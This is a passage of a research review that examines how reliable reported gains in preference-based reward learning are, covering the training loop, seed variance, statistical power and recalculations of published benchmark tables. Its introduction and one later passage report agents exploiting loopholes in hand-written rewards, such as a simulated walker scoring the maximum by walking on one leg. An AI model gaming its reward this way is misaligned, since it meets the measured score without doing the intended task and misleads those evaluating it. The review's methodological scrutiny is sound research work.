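# How reliable are the reported gains in preference-based reward learning research

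## What preference-based reward learning is and what it counts as a gain

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for training an artificial agent from comparisons. A teacher looks at two samples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from many such choices. This function assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent trains to make its total reward as high as possible. The methods belong to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Normally an engineer writes the reward function by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this often goes wrong because success in many tasks is hard to define formally, and agents exploit loopholes that earn high reward for the wrong behaviour.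 Comparisons remove the need to write a reward function by hand, since the teacher only has to recognise better behaviour when they see it.

Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) in 2011. In its most common form today, PbRL fits a reward function to comparisons between pairs of behaviours and trains the agent on that function. The better-known term reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later as another name for the same thing. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers increasingly use it for a wider field that also includes corrections, advice and feedback in ordinary language.

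The teacher's time is the main constraint, because a simulated robot can easily practise for thousands of hours, while each comparison takes a person several seconds. Researchers therefore judge new PbRL methods largely by their feedback efficiency, meaning how well a method performs with a given number of labels, or how few labels it needs to reach a given performance. Since 2017, many papers have reported improvements on this measure. How reliable those reports are depends on details of how the experiments work.

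### The training loop

PbRL took its modern form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined it with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system uses one network as the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and another as the reward model, which predicts what the teacher prefers and whose output serves as the reward.

Training runs in a loop. The agent acts in its environment, and the software records what it does. The software cuts short clips from the recordings, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments, and shows them to the teacher in pairs, called queries. The teacher picks one clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the software discards the pair. The software then fits the reward model to all the answers so far. Meanwhile, an ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's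 output as if it were the real reward. As the policy improves, the agent behaves differently, which provides new clips for the next queries.

Collecting labels throughout training matters because when Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which produced endless rallies.

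To turn choices into numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how preferences arise. Almost all of this research uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over every step of clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

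Chess ratings work in much the same way, with a difference in points standing for a chance of winning. The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled pair is

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and 0.5 if the teacher called them equal.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The formula then puts the chance that the teacher prefers A at about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the teacher chooses A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the teacher chooses B. Training changes the network's weights much more in the second case. If the teacher chose A and training widens the gap between the totals from 1 to 2, the predicted probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding 5 to both totals would change nothing,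 because the formula uses only their difference. Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues normalized the output to an average of zero.

They also trained an ensemble of several reward models and preferred to query pairs on which the models disagreed. Most later methods kept the ensemble, usually with three models, and some also used it for other purposes.

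### A line of falling label counts

Researchers mostly measure success on tasks that already have a reward function. They hide this ground-truth reward from the agent and use it to score the finished agent and to run a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries in place of a person. With 700 labels, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched RL trained on the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, and with 1,400 simulated labels they did slightly better. Their main claim was that the teacher needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Each robotics curve averages five training runs for the simulated teacher but comes from a single run for human teachers.

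Four years later, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) cut the number of labels again with a method called *PEBBLE*. The 2017 system used "on-policy" RL algorithms, which learn only from the agent's latest behaviour. This wastes data, but it avoids training on old rewards that are out of date because the reward model has changed. PEBBLE uses an "off-policy" algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE relabels all the stored experience with the new rewards. It also adds unsupervised pre-training before the first query, rewarding the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show the teacher varied behaviour instead of random movements.

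Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their reimplementation of the 2017 method, which uses the on-policy algorithm PPO. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched the score of SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with at least as many queries (up to 2,100). Comparing each method with its own true-reward version was sensible because SAC and PPO differ in strength even without preference learning. But the gain can't be credited to PEBBLE as a whole, because Preference PPO also improved on two of the three tasks when it was given the same pre-training.

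PEBBLE became the base on which others built.

- Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, add free training data by letting the reward model label extra pairs itself when it is at least 99% confident, and by cropping clips to make new examples.
- Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose RUNE, which pays the agent a bonus for going where the reward models disagree.
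- Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, also tune the reward model so that the agent's Q-function, its running estimate of future reward, predicts the teacher's answers correctly.

Each of the three papers reports better performance than PEBBLE from the same number of labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) surveys four later methods, including QPA, which chooses queries close to the agent's current behaviour, and RIME, which filters out unreliable labels. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) is still built on PEBBLE. It is tested on four simulated tasks, one of them with budgets from 500 to 5,000 comparisons. *UBP2* (2026) takes a different approach to the same goal, in which the agent learns a model of its environment as it goes and uses uncertainty to guide its exploration.

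### The B-Pref benchmark

Comparing such methods requires common tasks and a common score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) supplied both in *B-Pref*, the first benchmark for PbRL on complex control tasks. Two of its four tasks, making a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot walk, come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies. The other two come from Meta-world, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In Button Press the arm has to push a button, and in Sweep Into it has to sweep an object into a hole.

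The basic teacher in the B-Pref benchmark always prefers the clip with the higher total ground-truth reward. B-Pref also includes teachers with deliberate faults. Most published results rely on a simulated teacher because it can answer thousands of queries instantly and for free.

Every method gets the same feedback budget, the total number of labelled queries it may use in a training run. The main score is the normalised return:

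$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return with learned reward}}{\text{average return with ground-truth reward}}$$

The return is the total true reward the agent collects in an episode. If an agent trained on preferences collects 720 points and the same algorithm trained on the true reward collects 900, the normalised return is 720/900, or 0.8. Researchers measure feedback efficiency by repeating the calculation with different feedback budgets. For the robot-arm tasks, they replace the return with the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

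Normalising makes tasks with different scales comparable, but the score also depends on the denominator. If a weak RL algorithm earns 450 points when trained on preferences and 500 when trained on the true reward, its normalised return is 0.9. This is higher than the score of the agent above, even though the weaker agent walks considerably worse. Readers also need the raw scores to tell which agent performs best.

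### What a claim of feedback efficiency looks like

Park and colleagues provide a typical example. In the Meta-world task Window Open, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward after 400 queries, while PEBBLE with the same 400 queries was far behind. Park and colleagues then turn this fixed-budget comparison into a ratio, writing that PEBBLE needs 2,500 queries to do as well, "about 6 times more". Ratios like this are easy to repeat in abstracts and later citations, but they are more fragile than the fixed-budget comparison. The 2,500 comes from the earlier PEBBLE paper, and if PEBBLE could already have matched SAC with 1,500 queries, the ratio would have been less than four.

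RUNE's results invite a similar reading. On Sweep Into, Liang and colleagues report these success rates, each a mean over five runs followed by the standard deviation:

| Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |

At face value, RUNE performs better with 5,000 labels than PEBBLE does with 10,000. Whether the table supports that conclusion depends on the numbers after the ± signs, which take some statistics to interpret.

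Training software randomly chooses starting weights for the networks, exploratory actions and candidate clips. A number called the seed fixes all these choices. Runs that differ only in their seeds are repeats of the same experiment, but their scores can differ a great deal.

The standard deviation measures how widely the individual runs scatter around their mean. PEBBLE's 0.8 ± 0.4 with 10,000 queries is exactly what four runs with perfect success and one with none would produce. The standard error measures something else: how far the mean itself would typically move if someone repeated the whole set of runs with new seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.4 divided by 2.24, or about 0.18. A confidence interval turns this into a range. Researchers build a 95% interval by a procedure that captures the true long-run mean in 95 of 100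 repetitions of the study. With only five runs the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, so PEBBLE's reaches from roughly 0.3 up to the maximum of 1. (Success rates that pile up at 0 and 1 fit the textbook formula badly, so this is a rough guide.)

RUNE's 0.9 is well within that range. The results in the table could equally come from a real halving of the labels needed or from one unlucky PEBBLE run. PEBBLE's average also did not improve with 5,000 extra labels, which is odd if the number of labels is what limits performance.

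The choice of measure for spread also affects how convincing a graph looks. The shaded bands in the PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net papers show standard deviations. Standard errors from the same runs would look more convincing because the bands would be less than half as wide where a curve averages five runs, and less than a third as wide where it averages ten. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues instead report 95% confidence intervals over ten runs, around the interquartile mean (IQM). The IQM is the average of the middle half of the runs, so one extreme result affects it less than it would an ordinary mean.

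### The version for language models

The same idea shapes the behaviour of chatbots. The standard RLHF procedure starts from a language model that engineers have already fine-tuned on good examples. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a labeller picks one, and a reward model learns from many such choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. RL then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point, the reference model. In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two of these stages can collapse into one. The best possible policy under the penalised objective has a known formula, and rearranging it expresses the reward of an answer through the policy itself: β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the model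 in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the language model directly on the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

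The function σ converts any number into a probability. DPO needs no separate reward model and no RL, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. Claims of progress in this branch tend to be about answer quality more than the number of labels. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, report that DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

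### Noisy, narrow, or measuring the wrong thing

A reported gain can be unreliable because it is noisy. The difference between two methods may come from the luck of a few seeds and may vanish or reverse when someone reruns the experiment. RUNE's apparent halving of the labels needed on Sweep Into could be noise, and so could SURF's advantage in locomotion. Park and colleagues found SURF well ahead of PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks, but Liu and colleagues, using the released code of both methods, found almost no difference on tasks with the same three simulated bodies. Different settings could also explain the disagreement, and telling the two explanations apart takes more runs under matched conditions.

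Other gains hold up under repetition, but only for certain tasks, budgets or settings. Liu and colleagues varied the budget on two tasks from 100 to 2,000 labels and found that Meta-Reward-Net's lead over PEBBLE and SURF shrank as the number of labels grew. The method may therefore be much less useful to someone with 2,000 labels than to someone with 100. Running more seeds at 100 labels would not have revealed this limit, because it appears only when the budget changes.

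The hardest failure to detect is a score that measures the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues found a clear example while testing PEBBLE. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward learned to walk on one leg and still earned the maximum score. When trained with 200 comparisons from a human teacher, it learned to use both legs. A perfect simulated teacher would have accepted the one-legged gait because it judges by the same hand-written reward, and running a hundred more seeds would not have revealed the problem.

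## How much results vary between identical training runs

A gap between two methods means little until researchers know how much one method's results vary between identical runs. Most careful measurements of this variation come from ordinary deep RL, in which a neural network trains on the true reward. They are a useful starting point for PbRL, which uses the same algorithms.

### When an algorithm appears to beat itself

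Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent ten times, changing only the random seed. The algorithm was TRPO, an on-policy method related to PPO, and the task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body has to run forward. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard error of that gap, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups do not really differ.

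Ten identical training runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split with a large difference shows that such differences can occur, but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured the frequency in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They first compared "Algo1" with "Algo2" on HalfCheetah, using five runs of each. Both were the same code, an off-policy algorithm called DDPG, but the test gave p = 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. They then took 42 runs of one DDPG version, repeatedly drew two groups at random and counted how often a test falsely found a difference between them. At a threshold of 0.05, this should happen 5% of the time. With five runs per group, the rate was slightly higher than 5% for the t-test and about 10% for a test based on resampling.

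False alarms at five seeds are therefore a moderate problem for a paper that runs one proper test, and a bigger problem for papers that run no test or that compare methods on many tasks and highlight the best result. Henderson and colleagues also found that some well-known papers averaged only their best few runs, and a statistical test can't correct for that selection.

The larger risk with few seeds is missing a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. Five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that if the true gap was as large as the observed one, a test with five runs of each version would miss it 51% of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran ten of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, with p = 0.0037.

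### How many seeds a difference needs

A short derivation gives the number of seeds for any comparison. Suppose a researcher runs each method with n seeds, and single runs of either method scatter with standard deviation σ. The variance of one average is σ²/n. The variances of two independent averages add, so the standard error of the gap between them is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The researcher announces a difference only if the observed gap exceeds z₁ standard errors. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. Suppose the true gap is Δ. The observed gap then scatters around Δ, and it exceeds the threshold 80% of the time only if Δ lies a further z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. This 80% is the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. Setting Δ = (z₁ + z₂)SE and solving for n gives

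$$n = \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For example, if two methods have true normalised returns of 0.80 and 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between seeds, the formula gives 15.7 × 0.0225 / 0.01 = 35.3, so the comparison needs 36 runs of each method. If the gap were 0.05, it would need four times as many.

The formula is slightly optimistic for small n, because the researcher also has to estimate σ. With that correction, five runs per method reliably detect only gaps of about two standard deviations or more, which is 0.30 in the example. An observed gap must reach about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant, and this inflates published gains. If the true gap is half a standard deviation, a five-seed study can report it as significant only when the observed gap is, by chance, about three times the true one.

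Luv Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the formula to RL training of language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a true gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Verma also warns that σ must be the standard deviation between separate training runs. The variation between checkpoints of a single run is easier to obtain, but it doesn't measure how much results would change with a new seed.

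The spread in scores between identical training runs is hard to estimate from only a few runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a researcher with a good estimate of the spread would choose 17 seeds, while one whose five-run pilot happened to understate it would choose seven.

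Yes-or-no outcomes need still more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory on small grid maps. Its three pilot seeds were enough to detect only large gaps in final success, of about 20 points. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task at all takes 93 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 369. Success rates on robot-arm tasks pose much the same problem when they cluster at 0 and 1.

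### Two tools for small samples

Benchmarks usually contain several tasks, and researchers want one overall score with a range that accurately reflects its uncertainty. The table below shows invented normalised returns for two methods on two tasks, with four runs of each.

| Method | Walking task | Pushing task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.82, 0.86, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.64, 0.70, 0.74 |
| B | 0.78, 0.80, 0.84, 0.88 | 0.56, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 |

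The ordinary means are 0.67 for A and 0.73 for B, so B seems clearly better. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools each method's eight scores, drops the two lowest and the two highest, and averages the rest. For A, the remaining scores are 0.64, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.82, which average 0.725. For B, the result is 0.735. B's lead shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, mostly because the IQM leaves out A's one failed run. The IQM describes a typical run well, but someone who can do only one training run would want to know that A sometimes fails completely.

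The stratified bootstrap estimates a range for the score by simulating repeats of the experiment. A program draws four scores at random from A's walking runs, putting each back before the next draw, and does the same for the pushing runs. "Stratified" means that it keeps the tasks separate, so every simulated repeat contains four runs of each. One repeat might contain 0.10, 0.10, 0.86 and 0.90 for walking and 0.60, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.70 for pushing, with an IQM of 0.645. The program does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the IQMs. For this table, the range is 0.51 to 0.80 for A and 0.70 to 0.77 for B. A's failed run barely changed its IQM but made its range four times as wide as B's.

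The bootstrap only resamples the existing runs, so it understates the uncertainty when there are very few. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that it works well with only ten. The two are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues pooled 26 tasks, which gave them 260 scores to resample. A paper that plots each task separately can resample only the runs from that task.

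### Published rankings that changed

Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine Atari 100k, a well-known benchmark in which an agent plays each of 26 Atari games for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and ranked methods by their median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of those runs to see what a paper with few runs could have reported.

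The published medians ranked an algorithm called OTR above one called DER, but with 100 runs of each, DER looked better. Small samples also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. Reliably detecting a true 25% improvement with the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Using the interquartile mean (IQM) instead took far fewer runs.

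Another change came mainly from a difference in scoring, which more runs alone would not have exposed. The published results put CURL above DER, but CURL's scores came from a procedure that takes a maximum over several evaluations, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way CURL had been scored, DER scored far higher than CURL. The same difference explained much of the reported advantage of a method called SUNRISE.

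They also reanalysed results on other benchmarks. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on. This finding is the most relevant to PbRL, since B-Pref takes its two walking tasks from the same suite. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, the method UCB-DrAC had been reported to improve on PLR, but its chance of scoring higher than PLR on a randomly chosen game was only 40–50%. Several other claimed improvements had a 50–70% chance.

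In the standard Atari benchmark, which allows much longer training, the intervals of M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, although M-IQN's paper had claimed a better median. The published runs therefore could not show which method ranked higher. Overlap does not prove that two methods are equal, and an interval for the difference between them would be a sharper test.

### How quickly the uncertainty shrinks

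Faster simulators now let researchers run more repeats. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) ran eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated tasks, in which the agent must earn reward while staying within a safety limit. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended above and below the mean by about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, the figure was about 5% on two of the easiest tasks but still about 30% on the hardest three.

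Tomilin and colleagues say that using more than five seeds helps little on most tasks, though they use ten for their main results. Five may be enough for a rough picture of one method, but an interval of 22% either side is too wide to separate two methods that differ by 10%. Going from five seeds to 20 should cut that width by at least half.

Three seeds can also understate the variation between runs, and readers can't tell from the reported results when this has happened. On two of the tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow shaded band around three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

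### Why some studies find little variation

Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, report more reassuring results for offline goal-reaching, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recordings how to reach any requested goal. They trained four algorithms on four tasks, with 64 combinations of settings and five seeds for each combination. The variance between seeds, which they call small, averaged between 0.001 and 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect success.

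The standard deviation between identical training runs is about 0.03 to 0.08, and Verma's high seed counts assume 0.05. The two sources give similar noise levels but differ in the size of the effect to be detected. On one maze task, 59% of the settings for one algorithm came close to its best result, compared with 3% for another, a difference too large for this noise to explain. Showing that one algorithm beats another by 5 points would still take 16 seeds per method at a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 36 at the noisy end of the range.

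The design also reduced the variation. The recordings are fixed, so unlucky exploration can't affect any run. Training has four phases, and from the second phase on, all runs of an algorithm on a task start from the same saved network. Their seeds then change only which data they see and which goals they practise. The average also includes many settings that hardly ever succeed, and a success rate near zero can't vary much. For two of the four algorithms, the more successful settings often varied more.

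A shared starting point may also explain the small spread in *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains a 35-billion-parameter language model to use tools in machine learning work. The scores of three RL runs from the same fine-tuned model had a standard deviation of 1 point or less. The new method led by about 21 points on familiar kinds of task, so three seeds were more than enough to support that result.

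Other results from RL on reasoning models are much less stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives with three seeds each. Under one objective, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign depended on the seed. The spread across seeds was about three times the average difference between the objectives.

Variation also depends on the agent's design. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) ran 40 seeds on each of five DeepMind Control tasks, chosen for their high variance, with an agent that sees only camera images. On the walking task, most runs learned well, but several failed early and never recovered. In the failed runs they examined, the network's outputs had grown so large that every action stayed at its limit, where the learning signal almost vanishes. Rescaling one layer of the network prevented this. Together with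 other fixes, it cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks to less than a third. By the formula above, a comparison would then need about a ninth as many seeds.

### Why a learned reward should add variation

PbRL inherits all of this randomness and adds its own. Let S be an agent's final score and r̂ the learned reward it trained on. A standard identity splits the variance of the score into two parts:

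$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid \hat r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[S \mid \hat r]\big)$$

Results from identical runs of preference-based RL (PbRL) vary for two reasons. Training would give different results even if every run used the same learned reward, and different runs also learn different rewards. Ordinary RL has only one reward function, so it lacks the second source of variation. PbRL results should therefore vary more, unless the learned reward happens to make training steadier or all runs score near the top or bottom of the scale.

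The learned reward differs between seeds for several reasons. The reward model starts from random weights, and chance affects which clips the teacher compares. With only a few hundred labels, many different reward functions fit the answers equally well. The reward also changes during training, and the feedback loop between the agent and the reward model can turn a small early difference into a large one.

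*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested an implementation of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on small diagnostic tasks and found high variance between seeds. The paper describes how this can happen. Suppose the agent reaches a good situation that no clip has shown before. The reward model's output there is arbitrary, and probably lower than its output for some familiar, mediocre situation. The agent then learns to avoid the good situation, so the teacher never sees it and cannot correct the mistake. A run with another seed may reach the same situation slightly later, with a better reward model, and succeed.

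Freire and colleagues conjecture this, and one of their experiments supports it. They made the agent act at random 10% of the time while it collected clips for comparison, which gives the teacher more varied behaviour to judge. Of the three changes they tried, this one gave the most stable results, and its average returns over 15 seeds matched or clearly exceeded those of the original version.

Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the variation to the reward model's starting weights. They used a version of PEBBLE on 7-by-7 and 15-by-15 grids, where the agent has to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Standard methods for choosing starting weights produced reward models that gave high values to some squares and low values to others, in a pattern that changed with the seed. The agent did much better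 when the high values happened to lie near the goal.

Their remedy is to train the reward model briefly, before the first query, to give the same value (0.4 in their example) to every state the agent visited during unsupervised pre-training. This requires no labels. On the smaller grid, it led to higher returns and less variation than the usual starting weights. Setting all the weights to zero also reduced the variation, but the agent performed poorly.

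Bjorck and colleagues found that starting weights hardly affect a run's final score. Pairs of runs that shared their initial networks and first experiences had almost unrelated scores. But the networks in those runs chose actions and estimated future reward, while the reward itself was fixed. A poor initial policy can recover because the true reward keeps correcting it, whereas a poor initial reward model is corrected only in situations covered by the teacher's few labels.

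Verma and Kambhampati's reward maps show this mechanism directly, but their evidence for the size of the effect is weak. Each curve averages only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. They also compared ways of setting the starting weights only with one another, not with the same agent trained on the true reward, so their results do not show how much more PbRL varies than that agent. The effect could be weaker on the usual robot tasks, where PEBBLE averages three reward models and their random starting errors partly cancel. It could also be stronger, because a few hundred labels cover far less of a robot's possible behaviour than of a 49-square grid.

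## Recalculating and rerunning the published comparisons

Researchers can check a published gain by recalculating its statistics from the printed numbers or by retraining the methods. Nobody without a method of their own appears to have published a replication of PEBBLE and all its successors. But researchers who propose newer methods retrain older ones as baselines, and their tables provide considerable evidence about whether the earlier gains can be reproduced.

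### RUNE's table, recalculated

RUNE is a good case for recalculation because Liang and colleagues reported a mean and standard deviation for seven tasks, each at two budgets. They added RUNE to PEBBLE on six tasks and to Preference PPO on Button Press. In two of the 14 comparisons, the success rate is 1 both with and without RUNE. The table shows the success rates in the other 12, over five runs each, with a t-value calculated from them.

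| Task | Queries | Without RUNE | With RUNE | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 | 0.5 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.2 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1 ± 0 | 1.0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.5 |
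| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1 ± 0 | 1.0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1 ± 0 | 1.0 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 | 1.5 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 | 1.3 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 | 0.8 |

With five runs of each method, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if t exceeds about 2.3, and the largest t in the table is 1.5. On Door Unlock, the gap is half its standard error. If both methods' results on that task have a standard deviation of 0.4, the sample-size formula gives 63 runs of each method to detect a true gap of 0.2.

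The standard deviations also show that some of the gaps come from single bad runs. Suppose five runs average 1 − d and none can score above 1. The standard deviation is largest when one run accounts for the whole shortfall. Four runs then lie d above the mean and one lies 4d below it, so the variance is (4d² + 16d²)/5 = 4d² and the standard deviation is 2d. PEBBLE's standard deviation is exactly twice its shortfall in four rows: Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, Door Open with 2,000, Door Close with 500 and Window Close with 500. In each, one bad run out of five produced PEBBLE's entire shortfall. On Door Unlock, RUNE had a failed run at each budget.

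(This reading assumes that the authors divided by five when they calculated the variance. Dividing by four would turn one failure in five into 0.8 ± 0.45, and 0.8 ± 0.4 appears four times in the table. The same arithmetic shows that 0.98 ± 0.08 on Drawer Open can't be right, because five runs with that mean can't spread by more than about 0.05. It is probably a misprint for 0.04.)

For Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, the data are therefore four successes out of five in one group and five out of five in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits such counts, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the failures were distributed at random among all the runs. Under that assumption, the single failure was equally likely to occur in either group, so the two-sided p-value is 1 and the comparison provides no evidence either way.

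Taken together, the rows of the table lead to a different conclusion, because RUNE is ahead in all 12. A sign test counts only the direction of each gap, not its size. If RUNE made no difference, each row would be a coin toss, and the chance of all 12 falling the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005.

That figure is too small because the 12 rows are not independent. Rows from the same task share that task's peculiarities, such as an early obstacle that extra exploration happens to overcome. They may also share part of their training. Liang and colleagues created the smaller budgets by ending the questions earlier in training, so two runs with the same seed would be identical up to that point. Counting each task once gives seven wins out of seven and a p-value of 0.016.

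Unequal tuning weakens the result further. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates for RUNE's exploration bonus and reported the best, while PEBBLE kept its original settings. If they chose the rate separately for each task, and all three versions of RUNE were really only as good as PEBBLE, each of the four averages would be equally likely to be the best. RUNE would then win three times out of four by chance, and seven times in a row 13% of the time.

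So the table gives weak evidence that RUNE helps and almost none about how much. One plausible benefit is that fewer runs fail. That would be valuable, but showing that a method cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs of each version.

### What happened when others trained the same methods

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net on nine tasks, with five seeds each and a perfect simulated teacher. The first four rows below give the average return at the end of training, and the others give the success rate on robot-arm tasks.

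| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 263 | 83 | 151 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 161 | 202 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 682 | 643 | 728 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 364 | 551 | 200 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42% | 26% | 20% | 48% |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% | 62% | 70% | 66% |
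| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% | 12% | 14% | 46% |

The three successors beat PEBBLE in 15 of the 27 possible comparisons and lose in 12, about what chance would give. On Walker-walk, the reported 95% intervals all overlap: 174 ± 100 for PEBBLE, 161 ± 62 for RUNE, 202 ± 95 for SURF and 215 ± 58 for Meta-Reward-Net.

Muslimani and Taylor did not test whether the differences between PEBBLE and its successors were significant, but this can be calculated from their numbers. Under Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two methods have equal spreads, Meta-Reward-Net's lead on Cheetah-run is the one significant difference among the 27, with p of about 0.02. One or two significant differences would be expected by chance alone.

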